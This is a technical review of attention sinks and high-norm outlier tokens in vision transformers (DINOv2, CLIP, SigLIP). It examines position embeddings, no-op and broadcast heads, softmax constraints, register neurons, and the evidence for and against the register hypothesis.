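Both interventions change the input to layer 1, but the post seems to measure their effect much later. In the swap experiment's baseline, the corner patches' vectors have a norm of 452.3, which matches the post's figure for layer 9 (the post counts layers from 0), just after their norm rises suddenly. The swap is therefore good evidence that position embeddings determine where the later sink forms. The evidence for the first layer is less direct, because the post reports that attention to these patches builds up from layer 0 but gives no figures for individual heads there.

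Models built on DINOv2 have sinks in the same corners, but this isn't independent confirmation. Depth Anything V2 started from DINOv2, and its developers updated all the parameters to estimate depth. Its sinks remain in the same four positions, although the maximum-to-median ratio of the column sums dropped from 292 to 200.

A positional cause is also compatible with the register explanation. The position embeddings are learned, so training could have shaped four of them to mark patches that the model uses as spare tokens. The swap shows how the heads find their target but doesn't show what they use it for.

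### The class token in CLIP and its absence in SigLIP

The class token is an even simpler target. In layer 1, its vector is the sum of a learned class embedding and its position embedding, neither of which depends on the image. Its key is therefore the same for every image, and if the queries share a component, that component can give this key a high score at every position. The value is also the same for every image, so a patch that attends to [CLS] in layer 1 receives no information about the image from it.

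In CLIP, early-layer heads attend to [CLS] almost entirely because of the class embedding. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* reports that zeroing this embedding eliminated 99% of the attention to [CLS], while zeroing the position embedding of [CLS] changed that attention by only 0.5%. DINOv2's corner patches and CLIP's class token can both appear as a vertical stripe in an attention matrix, but the stripes come from different parts of the input.

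SigLIP is a useful comparison because it is trained in a similar way to CLIP but has no [CLS] token. Its strongest sinks are four patches in the bottom-left corner, which are in place by layer 4. The post attributes them to the position embeddings, as in DINOv2. The post concludes that without [CLS] to absorb surplus attention, the model has to use patches, and that the architecture rather than the training objective determines the mechanism.

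Corner sinks don't require the absence of [CLS], since DINOv2 has a class token and still develops them. CLIP and SigLIP were also trained separately, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the class token. The comparison does show that a ViT without [CLS] can concentrate attention on fixed patches early in the network, as the register explanation would predict.

### From [CLS] in early layers to patches in later ones

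Fesser and colleagues found the main sink moving from [CLS] to patches in three large models, DINOv2-L, DINOv2-G and OpenCLIP-L (an open reproduction of CLIP). They saw the same change in EVA Giant, another large ViT, and less clearly in the large version of OpenAI's CLIP.

*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) shows the change in more detail for CLIP ViT-L/14, using attention averaged over heads for one image. In layers 9 and 10, the patches that will become sinks attend strongly to [CLS] and to themselves. In layers 11 to 13, a large share of every token's attention goes to these patches. The change is not always permanent, since [CLS] was again the strongest sink at the end of the smaller CLIP model that *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* studied.

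The early lead of [CLS] could be consistent with the post's account of DINOv2, where attention to the corner patches builds up from the first layer. A corner patch could attract a growing minority of the attention for several layers while [CLS] still received the most. The findings may also differ because the post used a different size of DINOv2 from Fesser and colleagues.

Fesser and colleagues also counted sinks in a ViT-L they trained without registers. A head counted as a sink if at least 90% of its queries gave half or more of their attention to the same token. On average, 0.45 of the 368 heads met this criterion per image, including 0.34 whose shared token was [CLS]. Sinks on patches were therefore rare in this model. However, the model had trained for only 50 epochs, and the count left out the first layer.

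Four other works also don't report the main target of each first-layer head, with the weight the head gives it, for DINOv2, CLIP or SigLIP. Walmer and colleagues examined every head in their six models, but their maps cover the patch grid and omit the weight on [CLS]. Fesser and colleagues mapped how often each head of DINOv2-L forms a sink, but they reported the change from [CLS] to patches by layer. The DINOv2 model in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* already has registers, so it can't show what early heads do without them. The blog post's figures for SigLIP describe whole layers.

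*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that could help show whether a sparse early head's effect comes through patches or through the class token. Li, Wang and colleagues had noticed that some heads always attend to the query patch itself, whatever the image shows, while others attend only to patches that contain the target object. To find out what a head contributes, they set parts of its attention matrix to zero, such as the attention among patches or the attention between patches and [CLS]. The method removes attention from patches to [CLS] and from [CLS] to patches together, so isolating the effect of patches attending to [CLS] would require zeroing the two directions separately.

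Li and colleagues also found that removing a head may considerably alter the model's intermediate representations but barely change its prediction, because later heads can compensate. Classification accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of whether an early head matters.

### Why a patch, if [CLS] is available?

A ViT with a class token already has one token that early heads can use without repurposing a patch token. In layer 1, [CLS] can do what a register would do, because neither depends on the image. If a first-layer head still gives most of its attention to a patch when attention to [CLS] is included in the total, the register explanation needs a reason why [CLS] was unsuitable.

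One possible reply is that [CLS] could be a poor target for heads that need something neutral, because the classifier reads it and training must therefore also make its vector a good starting point for describing the image. This reply is weaker for layer 1, where [CLS] doesn't yet hold anything about the image, than for later layers, where it does. That would fit the shift from attending to [CLS] in early layers to attending to patches in later ones, but the shift could also occur because some patches start to draw attention for other reasons.

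Another reply is that one spare token isn't enough. Different heads can share [CLS] because each has its own value matrix and can get a different vector from it, but within one head [CLS] supplies only one vector. A head that has to add one fixed vector to some patches and a different one to others would need a second token. Some queries should then attend to [CLS] and others to the favoured patch. A head in which nearly every query attends to the patch and ignores [CLS] would be harder to explain this way.

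The favoured patch also contains pixels, which [CLS] lacks in layer 1. If those pixels affect what the head adds to the other tokens, a register couldn't fully replace the patch, because a register is the same for every image when it enters the first layer.

SigLIP has no [CLS] token, so its early heads are more likely than those in DINOv2 or CLIP to use patches because no other token is available. The blog post's results don't settle this, since they don't include a SigLIP model trained with an extra token.

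## Using one token to do nothing or to send the same signal everywhere

Position embeddings and the class token can explain why many queries attend to the same token, but the effect of that attention depends on the token's value vector. If the vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which researchers call a no-op. If it has an ordinary length, the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends there, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcast. Both cases produce the same vertical stripe in the attention matrix.

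### Why a head might need to do nothing

Suppose a head links the wheels of a vehicle. A wheel patch attends to the other wheels and receives their value vectors. A sky patch has no relevant patches to attend to, but its attention weights must still sum to 1. If it spreads them evenly, the head adds the average value vector of the whole image to the sky patch. If it puts nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, the sky patch stays almost unchanged.

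Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, put this as a formula for language models. If the sink $s$ has a value vector of zero, the head's output at token $i$ is

$$o_i = (1 - A_{is}) \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{is}}$$

The sum is the output the head would give without the sink, and the factor in front scales it down. With 0.9 of the attention on the sink, the sum is scaled to a tenth. The remaining attention on other tokens is therefore not necessarily noise. A patch map rescaled to sum to 1 would correctly show where the query's information comes from, but not how much the sink weakens it.

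In several language models, the sink is the first token, and its value vector is close to zero. Fu and colleagues set that vector to exactly zero and found almost no loss in performance.

A head whose output is never useful doesn't need a sink, because training could shrink its value matrix instead. The no-op explanation therefore fits heads that are active for some queries or images and idle for others. It fits poorly when every query attends to the same token in every image, because a no-op head like that would never do anything.

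### From BERT to background patches

The idea comes from work on BERT, an early language model from Google. Clark and colleagues noticed in 2019 that many of its heads attended almost entirely to the separator token, which marks the end of a piece of text. They suggested that a head does this when its function doesn't apply to the current token.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) connected this behaviour to a problem with quantization, which stores a network's numbers at low precision, such as 8 bits. A few extremely large activations make quantization difficult because the available range has to cover them. In the late layers of a BERT model, over 97% of these outliers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. A head associated with the outliers gave almost all its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small, so the head's output was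 often close to zero.

Bondarenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in ViT-S/16, which has only 22 million parameters. Most outliers in the output of layer 11 were at uninformative patches, such as those in the background, and a head in layer 12 gave those same patches most of its attention. Their value vectors were clearly smaller than those of other patches, but not as close to zero as in BERT. The researchers suggest that the model's small size or shorter training might explain the difference. The head therefore had some effect, but less than one would expect from its attention map. Because it is in the last layer, it is only indirect evidence about heads in early layers.

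### How large a score gap the softmax requires

Suppose one token's attention score is higher than the others by $g$, and the other $n-1$ scores are equal. The token's weight is $e^g / (e^g + n - 1)$. Setting this to at least $1-\varepsilon$ and solving for $g$ gives

$$g \geq \ln \frac{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

For ViT-B/16, with $n = 197$, a weight of 90% requires a gap of about 7.5. Because the model divides the dot product of query and key by 8, the dot products have to differ by about 60. A weight of 99% requires a gap of 9.9, and 99.9% requires 12.2, but no finite gap gives exactly 100%.

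Bondarenko and colleagues built their explanation of outliers on this last fact. Since the other tokens always keep some weight, training continues to favour a larger gap, and the outliers keep growing. LayerNorm makes the growth more extreme. If one of the 768 numbers in a token vector is 10 and the rest are about 1 in size, LayerNorm turns the 10 into about 9.4. If that number is 100 instead, LayerNorm turns it into only about 27, and the output can't exceed 27.7 (before the learned scale) however large the input is. An MLP in the previous layer therefore has to produce a very large number for a moderate gain in the next layer's attention scores.

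In layer 1 there is no previous MLP, so the gap has to come from the embeddings or from the query and key matrices. Fesser and colleagues use a simple construction to show how these can substitute for each other. If the head responds to a single direction $u$, the sink's score is

$$S_{is} = \frac{\lambda_i\, \sigma\, \gamma_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_s$ measure how far the query token and the sink extend along $u$, $\sigma$ is the strength with which the query and key matrices amplify that direction, and $d_h$ is the head's dimension (64 in ViT-B/16). Doubling $\sigma$ has the same effect as doubling $\gamma_s$. A strong sink therefore doesn't require an outlier token, and a first-layer head can be sparse without one.

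Bondarenko and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the softmax so that heads could output nothing without a sink. Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off anything below 0:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \gamma < 0$$

In a clipped softmax with $\gamma = -0.03$, a setting that worked well for BERT, every weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. A head that spread its attention evenly over 197 tokens would therefore output zero. Training ViT-S/16 with a clipped softmax reduced the average size of the largest activation from 359 to 74. Accuracy stayed near 81%, and accuracy after 8-bit quantization rose from 69% to 80%.

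This is good evidence that the softmax constraint contributes to outliers. It is weaker evidence about sinks, because these ViT experiments measured activations and accuracy but not how often heads were idle.

### When a sink is unavoidable

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force a softmax head to form a sink. In the paper's task, each sequence starts with a fixed token that has no content, followed by random vectors, one of which has a trigger mark. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the vectors so far, excluding the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. The task imitates the behavior of heads in real language models, such as one in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

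Under the theorem, as a single attention layer's worst-case error approaches zero, the attention on the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger, for almost all sequences. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a non-trigger position puts noticeable weight on ordinary tokens. Its output can be zero only if the value matrix maps those tokens to nearly zero. But the trigger position has to copy tokens of the same kind, which it can't do if the value matrix maps them to nearly zero.

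This result depends on the softmax. Ran-Milo also constructed a solution with ReLU attention, where negative scores become zero and the weights don't have to sum to 1. It solves the task perfectly without attending to the start token at the idle positions.

The theorem doesn't cover ViTs directly. Its model has no MLPs, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the input always includes a token without content. The result is also weaker for models with several layers, since it guarantees a sink in only one layer and at only one position.

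The argument about the value matrix does apply to a patch in layer 1. Ignoring LayerNorm and constant terms, the value vector of a corner patch is $W_V e + W_V p$, where $e$ comes from its pixels, $p$ is its position embedding and $W_V$ is the head's value matrix. For this to be close to zero in every image, $W_V$ must remove nearly everything that the corner's pixels can contribute. Because the head uses the same $W_V$ for all patches, it would then pass on little about any patch's pixels. The class token contains no pixel information in layer 1, so $W_V$ has to cancel only one fixed vector.

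Plain patches may be an exception, because $W_V$ could remove flat colours but keep edges and textures. A corner that shows clear sky would then have a small value vector, but the same corner would be a poor no-op target in a photograph where it shows leaves. The no-op account therefore predicts that an idle first-layer head will attend to [CLS] or to plain patches, not to a fixed corner regardless of its contents. The restriction is weaker from layer 2 onwards, because earlier layers can change what a patch token contains.

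### How small the value vector must be

Fesser and colleagues make the link between no-ops and value vectors exact. Suppose every query in some set gives token $s$ at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, and the head's output for each of these queries has length at most $\delta$. Let $V$ be the length of the longest value vector among the other tokens. Then

$$\|v_s\| \leq \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

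To prove this, split the output into the sink's part and the rest, $o_i = A_{is} v_s + r_i$. The rest has a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$, so its length is at most $\varepsilon V$. It follows that

$$(1-\varepsilon)\|v_s\| \leq A_{is}\|v_s\| = \|o_i - r_i\| \leq \delta + \varepsilon V$$

and dividing by $1-\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

If a sink receives at least 90% of the attention and the head's output is at most 5% as long as $V$, the sink's value vector can be at most one sixth as long as $V$. If the sink receives all the attention and the head's output is zero, the sink's value vector must also be zero.

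The bound is much less useful for weaker sinks. If a token receives only half of the attention, its value vector could be as long as $V$ even though the head outputs nothing, because the other tokens could cancel it. The other tokens would have to add up to the same opposite vector for every query, which seems hard to arrange on varied images, but the bound doesn't exclude it.

A small value vector also doesn't guarantee a no-op. Suppose the sink receives 90% of the attention and its value vector is a fifth as long as the others. The head's output could still be up to 28% as long as an ordinary value vector, with 18 points from the sink and up to 10 from the other tokens. The comparison should also account for the matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream, since this matrix can lengthen vectors in some directions and shorten them in others.

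### Why broadcast gives a rank-one update

In a broadcast head, the sink's value vector is not small. Each query receives approximately $A_{is} v_s$, so the vectors that the head adds to different tokens are all multiples of $v_s$. If we stack them into a matrix with one row per token, we get

$$O = a_s v_s^\top + R$$

where $a_s$ is the sink's column of the attention matrix. The first term has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. $R$ comes from the other tokens, and none of its rows is longer than $\varepsilon V$.

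To measure how close a real update $U$ is to rank one, Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank,

$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are the singular values, the strengths of the independent patterns that make up the matrix. A stable rank of 1 means there is only one such pattern. If every query gives the sink 90% of its attention and all the value vectors are equally long, the stable rank is at most about 1.01 when the leftover parts are perpendicular to $v_s$.

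A stable rank near 1 doesn't prove that a head has a broadcast sink. If all queries spread their attention in the same diffuse way, they all receive the same average, so the update also has rank one. This would happen in the late heads where Park and colleagues found nearly identical attention maps for different queries. A no-op head can also have a rank-one update if its small remaining output is the same for every query, because stable rank doesn't depend on the size of the update. To identify a broadcast sink, we therefore also need to check that most queries attend to one token and that this token's value vector has an ordinary length.

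Adding the same vector to all tokens preserves the differences between them. For example, if two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding (3, 3) to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.96, but the difference between them is still (1, −1). A rise in cosine similarity after a broadcast therefore doesn't show that the tokens have lost their individual information.

### What trained toy models do

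Fesser and colleagues trained one small model on a task that requires no-ops and another on a task that requires broadcasting. In the no-op task, a single attention head receives 32 random vectors as tokens. It must output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed direction and a copy of the token for the others.

In every trained model, the head used one token as a sink. It gave that token a value vector close to zero and sent it the attention of the tokens that needed no update. In principle, the head could instead have mixed value vectors that cancel each other. The query and key matrices also amplified one direction far more strongly than those in a control model that almost never had to output zero. This matches the construction in which a large $\sigma$ creates the score gap.

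The sink appeared fastest when about half of the tokens needed no update, but it also appeared when the share was as low as 10% or as high as 90%. A sink also formed when the target output was one tenth the size of the input instead of exactly zero. Real heads may therefore form sinks even if they only need to weaken their output for some tokens.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to add a transformed copy of one vector to every token. The value vectors of the sink and of the other tokens both had an average length of about 5.5. The attention update that did the broadcasting had a stable rank of about 1. In the model that Fesser and colleagues describe in most detail, the first layer did the broadcasting, and in the second layer each token attended mainly to itself.

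To check that the sink supplied the signal, the researchers set its value vector to zero or redirected attention away from it. Either intervention disrupted the task far more than the same intervention on an ordinary token, and it changed all the receiving tokens in a similar way.

The researchers then replaced the sink's value vector with its counterpart from another sequence, the donor. In the second layer, this moved the outputs towards the correct answer for the donor's signal. Using the value vector of an ordinary donor token instead changed the outputs by a similar amount, but made them match the donor's answer less well than they did with no replacement. So the effect depended on the value vector's contents, not just on disturbing a token that received a lot of attention.

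The same replacement in the first layer had only a weak effect, reducing the error relative to the donor's answer from 1.914 to 1.868. The second layer therefore carried the signal in this experiment, while the first layer carried it in the model described above, so training can evidently produce the broadcast in either layer.

Giving a model a suitable place for shared information doesn't guarantee that it will stop repurposing an ordinary token, so the lack of such a place may not be the only reason models do this. In another experiment on this task, the researchers added a separate pathway that could collect information from all tokens and send it back to them without using attention. The model still broadcast through attention, with the second layer putting 70% of its attention on the source token. This fell below 1% only when training also penalised shared updates in the attention layers,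 and the task error then rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

### Both kinds of sink in pretrained models

The heads in DINOv2-L that form sinks on nearly 80% of inputs could be idle on most images and active on the rest. They could also be broadcasting, since a head might broadcast a signal on only some images.

To distinguish no-ops from broadcasts, Fesser and colleagues compared the length of each sink's value vector in DINOv2-G with those of other tokens and computed the stable rank of the attention update. The sinks formed two clusters. In the early-to-middle layers, their value vectors were less than 0.2 times the usual length, as expected for no-ops. In deeper layers, the value vectors had ordinary lengths and the updates had rank one, as expected for broadcasts. Both kinds of sink also occur in OpenAI's large CLIP model and on the register tokens of a version of DINOv2-G that has them. The paper's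 text attributes the two clusters to the ordinary DINOv2-G, but one caption attributes them to the version with registers, so the measurement would be worth repeating before relying on it for models without registers.

These results conflict with the usual description of sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes sinks in ViTs as background patches that contain little information. That fits a no-op sink, but a broadcast sink has to supply a substantial vector, even if the pixels of its patch are plain.

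In the ViT-L that the researchers trained without registers, about a quarter of the sinks don't clearly belong to either group. The model had 0.45 sinks per image, of which 0.25 had a value vector at most 0.2 times the average length, 0.09 had one at least half the average length, and 0.11 had one in between.

The count of no-op sinks also depends heavily on the definition. When Fesser and colleagues raised the share of queries that must give the token at least half their attention from 90% to 100%, the count fell from 0.25 to 0.02 per image. A few active queries in a head would be enough to cause this drop, and the no-op account predicts that such queries exist.

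The researchers also ran causal tests on sinks in pretrained ViTs. They zeroed the sinks' value vectors, replaced them with those of ordinary tokens or of sinks from other images, and removed the attention to the sinks. Zeroing the value vector of a no-op sink should change little, because the vector is already small. But removing the attention can have a large effect even if the sink supplied no information. If a sink has 90% of the attention and an experimenter removes it and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, every other token contributes ten times as much. For a broadcast sink, zeroing the value vector should matter as well.

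Replacing the value vector with one from another image tests whether the signal is specific to the image. In these models, the sinks broadcast largely the same vector for every image, whereas in the toy task the signal changed with every sequence. This result gives little support to the idea that sink tokens store a summary of each image.

A fixed signal may still be useful. A bias term adds the same vector to every token, but a head can add more of the signal to some tokens than to others, because the attention weight on the sink depends on the query.

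### What this means for early sparse heads

A no-op could plausibly explain stripe heads in early layers, since the sinks with small value vectors in DINOv2-G occur in its early-to-middle layers. But [CLS] is the main sink in that model's early layers, so the no-op cluster may consist largely of heads that attend to [CLS]. If so, a no-op wouldn't explain why other early heads prefer a patch. Testing this would require measuring the value vectors of [CLS] sinks and patch sinks separately in each layer.

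The first layer needs to be measured separately, because a cluster that spans the early-to-middle layers isn't specific to layer 1. Broadcasting is also more limited there. A head can add a constant to selected tokens, but it can't distribute a summary of the image because no token has received information from the rest of the image yet.

Many sparse heads fall outside these results because Fesser and colleagues study only heads in which many queries share a target. An offset head in which each patch attends to its left-hand neighbour is sparse but has no sink. Its output can have a high rank because each token receives a different vector, and its value vectors may contain a lot of useful information. The same is true of content-following heads in which every query has its own target.

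For stripe heads, both functions are compatible with the weak version of the register explanation, and neither requires the model to be short of storage. Even a head that broadcasts a fixed vector can produce it from its learned weights, without storing anything about the image.

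## High-norm patches in the middle layers and the origin of the register explanation

The idea that ViTs lack spare tokens came from a puzzle about the output of DINOv2, not from studying early attention heads. LOST, a method that finds objects in images without labels by comparing patch features, worked well with the original DINO but poorly with DINOv2, even though DINOv2 does well on most benchmarks. Darcet and colleagues looked for the reason and found a small group of patch tokens whose vectors had extremely high norms.

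### What Darcet and colleagues measured

In DINOv2-g, the largest version of DINOv2, most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100 at the output, but a separate group had much higher norms. The two groups formed separate peaks in the histogram of norms, so the researchers set a cutoff between them by hand. They chose 150, and 2.37% of the patch tokens exceeded it, which would be about six patches in a 16 × 16 grid. A suitable cutoff can differ from model to model.

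In DINOv2-g, which has 40 layers, these outlier tokens separated from the other patches around layer 15. They appeared only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes compared had outliers, but OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a ViT trained on class labels, had them even in their base-size versions. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training cause the outliers.

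To find out where outliers arise, the researchers compared each patch with its four neighbours just after the patch embedding. The patches that later became outliers were very similar to their neighbours, as patches of sky or plain wall would be, so the model could lose their contents without losing much information about the image.

The researchers then trained linear probes, simple models that test what information one can read from a network's vectors. A probe that predicted position was correct for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 respectively. A probe that reconstructed the patch's pixels also did worse on outliers, with an error of 25.23 compared with 18.38 for ordinary tokens. Outliers had therefore lost much of their local information, but not all of it, since 22.8% is still far above chance.

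However, outliers held more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens did. The researchers trained a classifier on one randomly chosen token from each image. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with an ordinary token, 79.1% with an outlier and 87.3% with [CLS]. On car models, it rose from 10.8% with an ordinary token to 85.2% with an outlier. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 varied classes, with 65.8% for an ordinary token and 69.0% for an outlier. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found a larger gap on ImageNet in DINOv2-L, with 84.5% for an outlier and 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image.

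### From the probes to the hypothesis

Darcet and colleagues hypothesize that "large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognize redundant tokens" and use them to "store, process and retrieve global information". They object to this only because it happens in patch tokens, which lose local information as a result.

Part of the register explanation follows closely from the measurements, which show that outliers lie on redundant patches and that a probe can predict the image's class from them. The claim that later layers retrieve this information is an inference. A probe is a new classifier trained to find information in a token, and it can succeed even if no later layer uses that information. For example, if a patch lost its own pixel information and took in an average of all the other patches, a probe might predict the image's class from it even if the average were a by-product with no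 function.

The claim that the model does this because it is short of space is a further inference. [CLS] already holds global information, and it gave higher accuracy than an outlier on 12 of the researchers' 14 datasets. They tested their hypothesis by adding registers, which removed the outliers from the patches. But this would also happen if outliers served some purpose other than storage that a register could serve equally well.

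Darcet and colleagues report in the paper's appendices that a large MAE model had no such artifacts. They suggest that this is because MAE's training loss concerns only individual patches, so training doesn't encourage the model to gather information about the whole image. The result fits the hypothesis, although MAE differs from the other models in other ways too.

The other observation fits less well. In OpenCLIP, outliers were visible in maps made from the keys and queries but not in maps made from the values. The value matrix seems to remove whatever makes these tokens unusual. Since a head passes on only values, the component that gives an outlier its high norm is probably not what other tokens retrieve from it. But this evidence comes from looking at maps, which could miss a smaller component that still carries useful information through the value matrix.

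### How a few neurons create an outlier

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traced the origin of outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 by recording the largest patch norm after each attention step and MLP, averaged over 1,000 images. This norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6 (counting from 0). The largest attention weight from [CLS] to any patch rose immediately afterwards.

Within that MLP, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the top outlier. The researchers then searched the earlier layers for neurons with high average activations where outliers would later form. They kept ten of the model's about 37,000 neurons and called them register neurons. Changing these neurons' activations in layer 5 or earlier also changed the activations in layer 6, so the model had started to select the future outliers before their norms jumped.

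To test whether these neurons cause outliers, the researchers picked a random patch. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to that patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became the outlier, and the attention from [CLS] moved to it. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave those neurons the high activations of the register neurons. The effect therefore also depends on the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, which for register neurons has very large values in a few dimensions.

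The researchers found the same mechanism in DINOv2-L, where the norms jumped after the MLP of layer 17 of 24, and fewer than 25 neurons stood out.

Moving outliers also confirmed that the affected patches lose local information. OpenAI's CLIP is vulnerable to images with misleading text, such as an object with the name of another object written across it. These attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time. When the researchers moved the outliers onto the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text in the image.

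*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* found that in CLIP ViT-L/14, future outlier patches attend to [CLS] just before they become attention sinks. They could acquire information about the whole image this way, in which case a good probe result would reflect copying from [CLS] rather than a separate memory. Each image usually has only two or three outliers, but when the researchers masked the strongest one from layer 9 onwards, another patch developed a high norm and attracted attention in its place. Masking that patch produced another substitute, and the substitutes appeared in a roughly fixed order.

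The substitutes may explain two results that otherwise conflict. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* zeroed up to eight sink patches in CLIP's middle layers, and accuracy stayed at about 54%. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, zeroing the register neurons reduced ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. If CLIP can replace a missing sink, removing a few patches would do little harm, but disabling the neurons that create outliers would do more because it would also prevent substitutes from forming. This remains a guess because the two experiments used different models.

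The loss of accuracy in OpenCLIP might seem to show that the model needs outliers as storage. A follow-up experiment in the same paper suggests otherwise. After zeroing the register neurons, the researchers gave each head one extra key $k_b$ and value $v_b$, which changes its output to

$$o_i = A_{ib}\, v_b + \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where the weights, including $A_{ib}$, still sum to 1. Both vectors were constants. The researchers had obtained them by moving the outliers to an extra token and averaging that token's keys and values over 1,000 images. This attention bias restored accuracy to exactly 71.3%, although it contained nothing about the particular image.

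For this model and task, the heads need something to attend to, but not the information an outlier may have stored about the image. This is the strongest evidence against the storage part of the hypothesis, and it is consistent with Fesser and colleagues' finding that sinks in pretrained ViTs broadcast largely the same vector for every image. Other tasks, such as locating objects, might depend more on the image-specific part of an outlier.

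### Whether length itself attracts attention

Outliers have very high norms and receive a lot of attention, but this doesn't show that the high norms cause the attention. *SinkPruner* (2026), which removes redundant image tokens from models that process images and text, concludes that they do, based on heat maps in which the attention peaks and high norms coincide. The heat maps would also match if the attention caused the high norms or if both had a common cause.

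*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* tested whether high norms attract attention at layer 9 of DINOv2. When the directions of the keys were swapped between sinks and other tokens while their lengths stayed the same, 99% of the attention moved with the directions. Swapping only the lengths changed the attention by less than 2%. Making the vectors of ordinary tokens 50 times as long drew no additional attention to them.

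LayerNorm removes differences in length between residual vectors before the head computes the keys. This explains why the sinks' keys in DINOv2 were only 1.07 times as long as those of other tokens, despite a large difference in residual norms. The keys differed in direction, with an alignment with the queries of 0.81 for sinks and 0.08 for other tokens. The post says the residual norms differed by a factor of 407, but 407 is the norm itself after layer 8, and the post's summary gives a ratio of 48.

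The norm-inflation test is less informative than the key swaps because LayerNorm nearly guarantees its result. The test also doesn't reproduce how outliers form. It multiplies a token vector by a constant, whereas register neurons add a long vector that points in nearly the same direction each time, which changes the token's direction.

Suppose two unrelated patch tokens each have 768 numbers of about size 1, and so a length of about 28. Making both 15 times as long leaves their cosine similarity near 0. Adding the same vector of length 400 to both original tokens raises it to about 0.995. After LayerNorm, these two tokens are almost identical, so any head that attends to one will also attend to the other.

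*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found this effect in language models. After an MLP adds extremely large values in a few dimensions, normalisation suppresses the other dimensions, so different tokens become nearly identical vectors with similarities close to 1. In DINOv2, the cosine similarity between sinks also reached 1.000 after their norms jumped. A token's norm can therefore matter indirectly, by fixing the direction that the heads respond to.

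*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports similar evidence from language models that also read images. In four such models, the researchers replaced the keys of eight random image tokens with the key of a text token that acts as a sink. These tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9% when the replacement was a random key of the same norm. Removing the sink key's direction from the image sinks reduced their share to zero, while removing a random direction left it unchanged.

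The comparison between models also suggests that stronger sinks need not have higher norms. In the blog post's figures, SigLIP has stronger sinks than DINOv2, but their norms are only 5.6 times as high as those of other tokens, compared with 48 times in DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, a reassessment of Darcet and colleagues' claims, also found patches in DINOv2-L that would count as attention sinks but not as outlier tokens, because they attracted unusually high attention in the last layer without having high norms at the output.

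### Three disagreements between the studies

Darcet and colleagues found outliers on uniform patches, mostly near the border of the image. Their explanation is that people usually photograph objects in the middle of the frame, with background around them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows outliers at different places in different images for DINOv2-L and CLIP ViT-L. In the blog post's DINOv2 model, however, they always lie in the same four corner patches.

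The studies used different sizes of DINOv2, which may be enough to explain the difference. Darcet and colleagues studied mainly DINOv2-g, while the post apparently used DINOv2-B. The post doesn't name its exact checkpoint, but it describes CLIP as having the same ViT-B backbone as DINOv2.

Position and content may also act together. When Darcet and colleagues mapped how often each position held an outlier in the official DINOv2 model, they saw vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens were outliers. They traced the stripes to how DINOv2's training code shrinks the grid of position embeddings from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7. When they corrected the resizing in their own models, the stripes disappeared, but outliers were still more common near the border. So position embeddings can influence where outliers form even when they aren't confined to fixed corners. The swap of position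 embeddings that moved the corner sinks would be worth repeating on the larger models.

Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in DINOv2 models smaller than the large version, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* also found none in DINOv2-B. Yet the blog post reports norms of 452.3 for corner patches and 14.8 for central patches in DINOv2-B.

Darcet and colleagues and the reassessment measured norms at the output, before the final LayerNorm, whereas the post's figures match its values for layer 9. In DINOv2-L, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found that the largest norms drop in the last layer, which made outliers hard to identify there. If the same happens in DINOv2-B, both findings could be correct. A histogram could also miss four corner patches, which make up only 0.3% of DINOv2's full-resolution 37 × 37 grid, but a map of the norms should show them. Plotting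 the norms after every layer of a known DINOv2-B checkpoint would settle the question.

The blog post reports that patch norms in CLIP stay flat throughout the network, even where patches act as sinks. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, by contrast, has clear norm outliers. CLIP and OpenCLIP have different weights and training data, so they need not behave alike.

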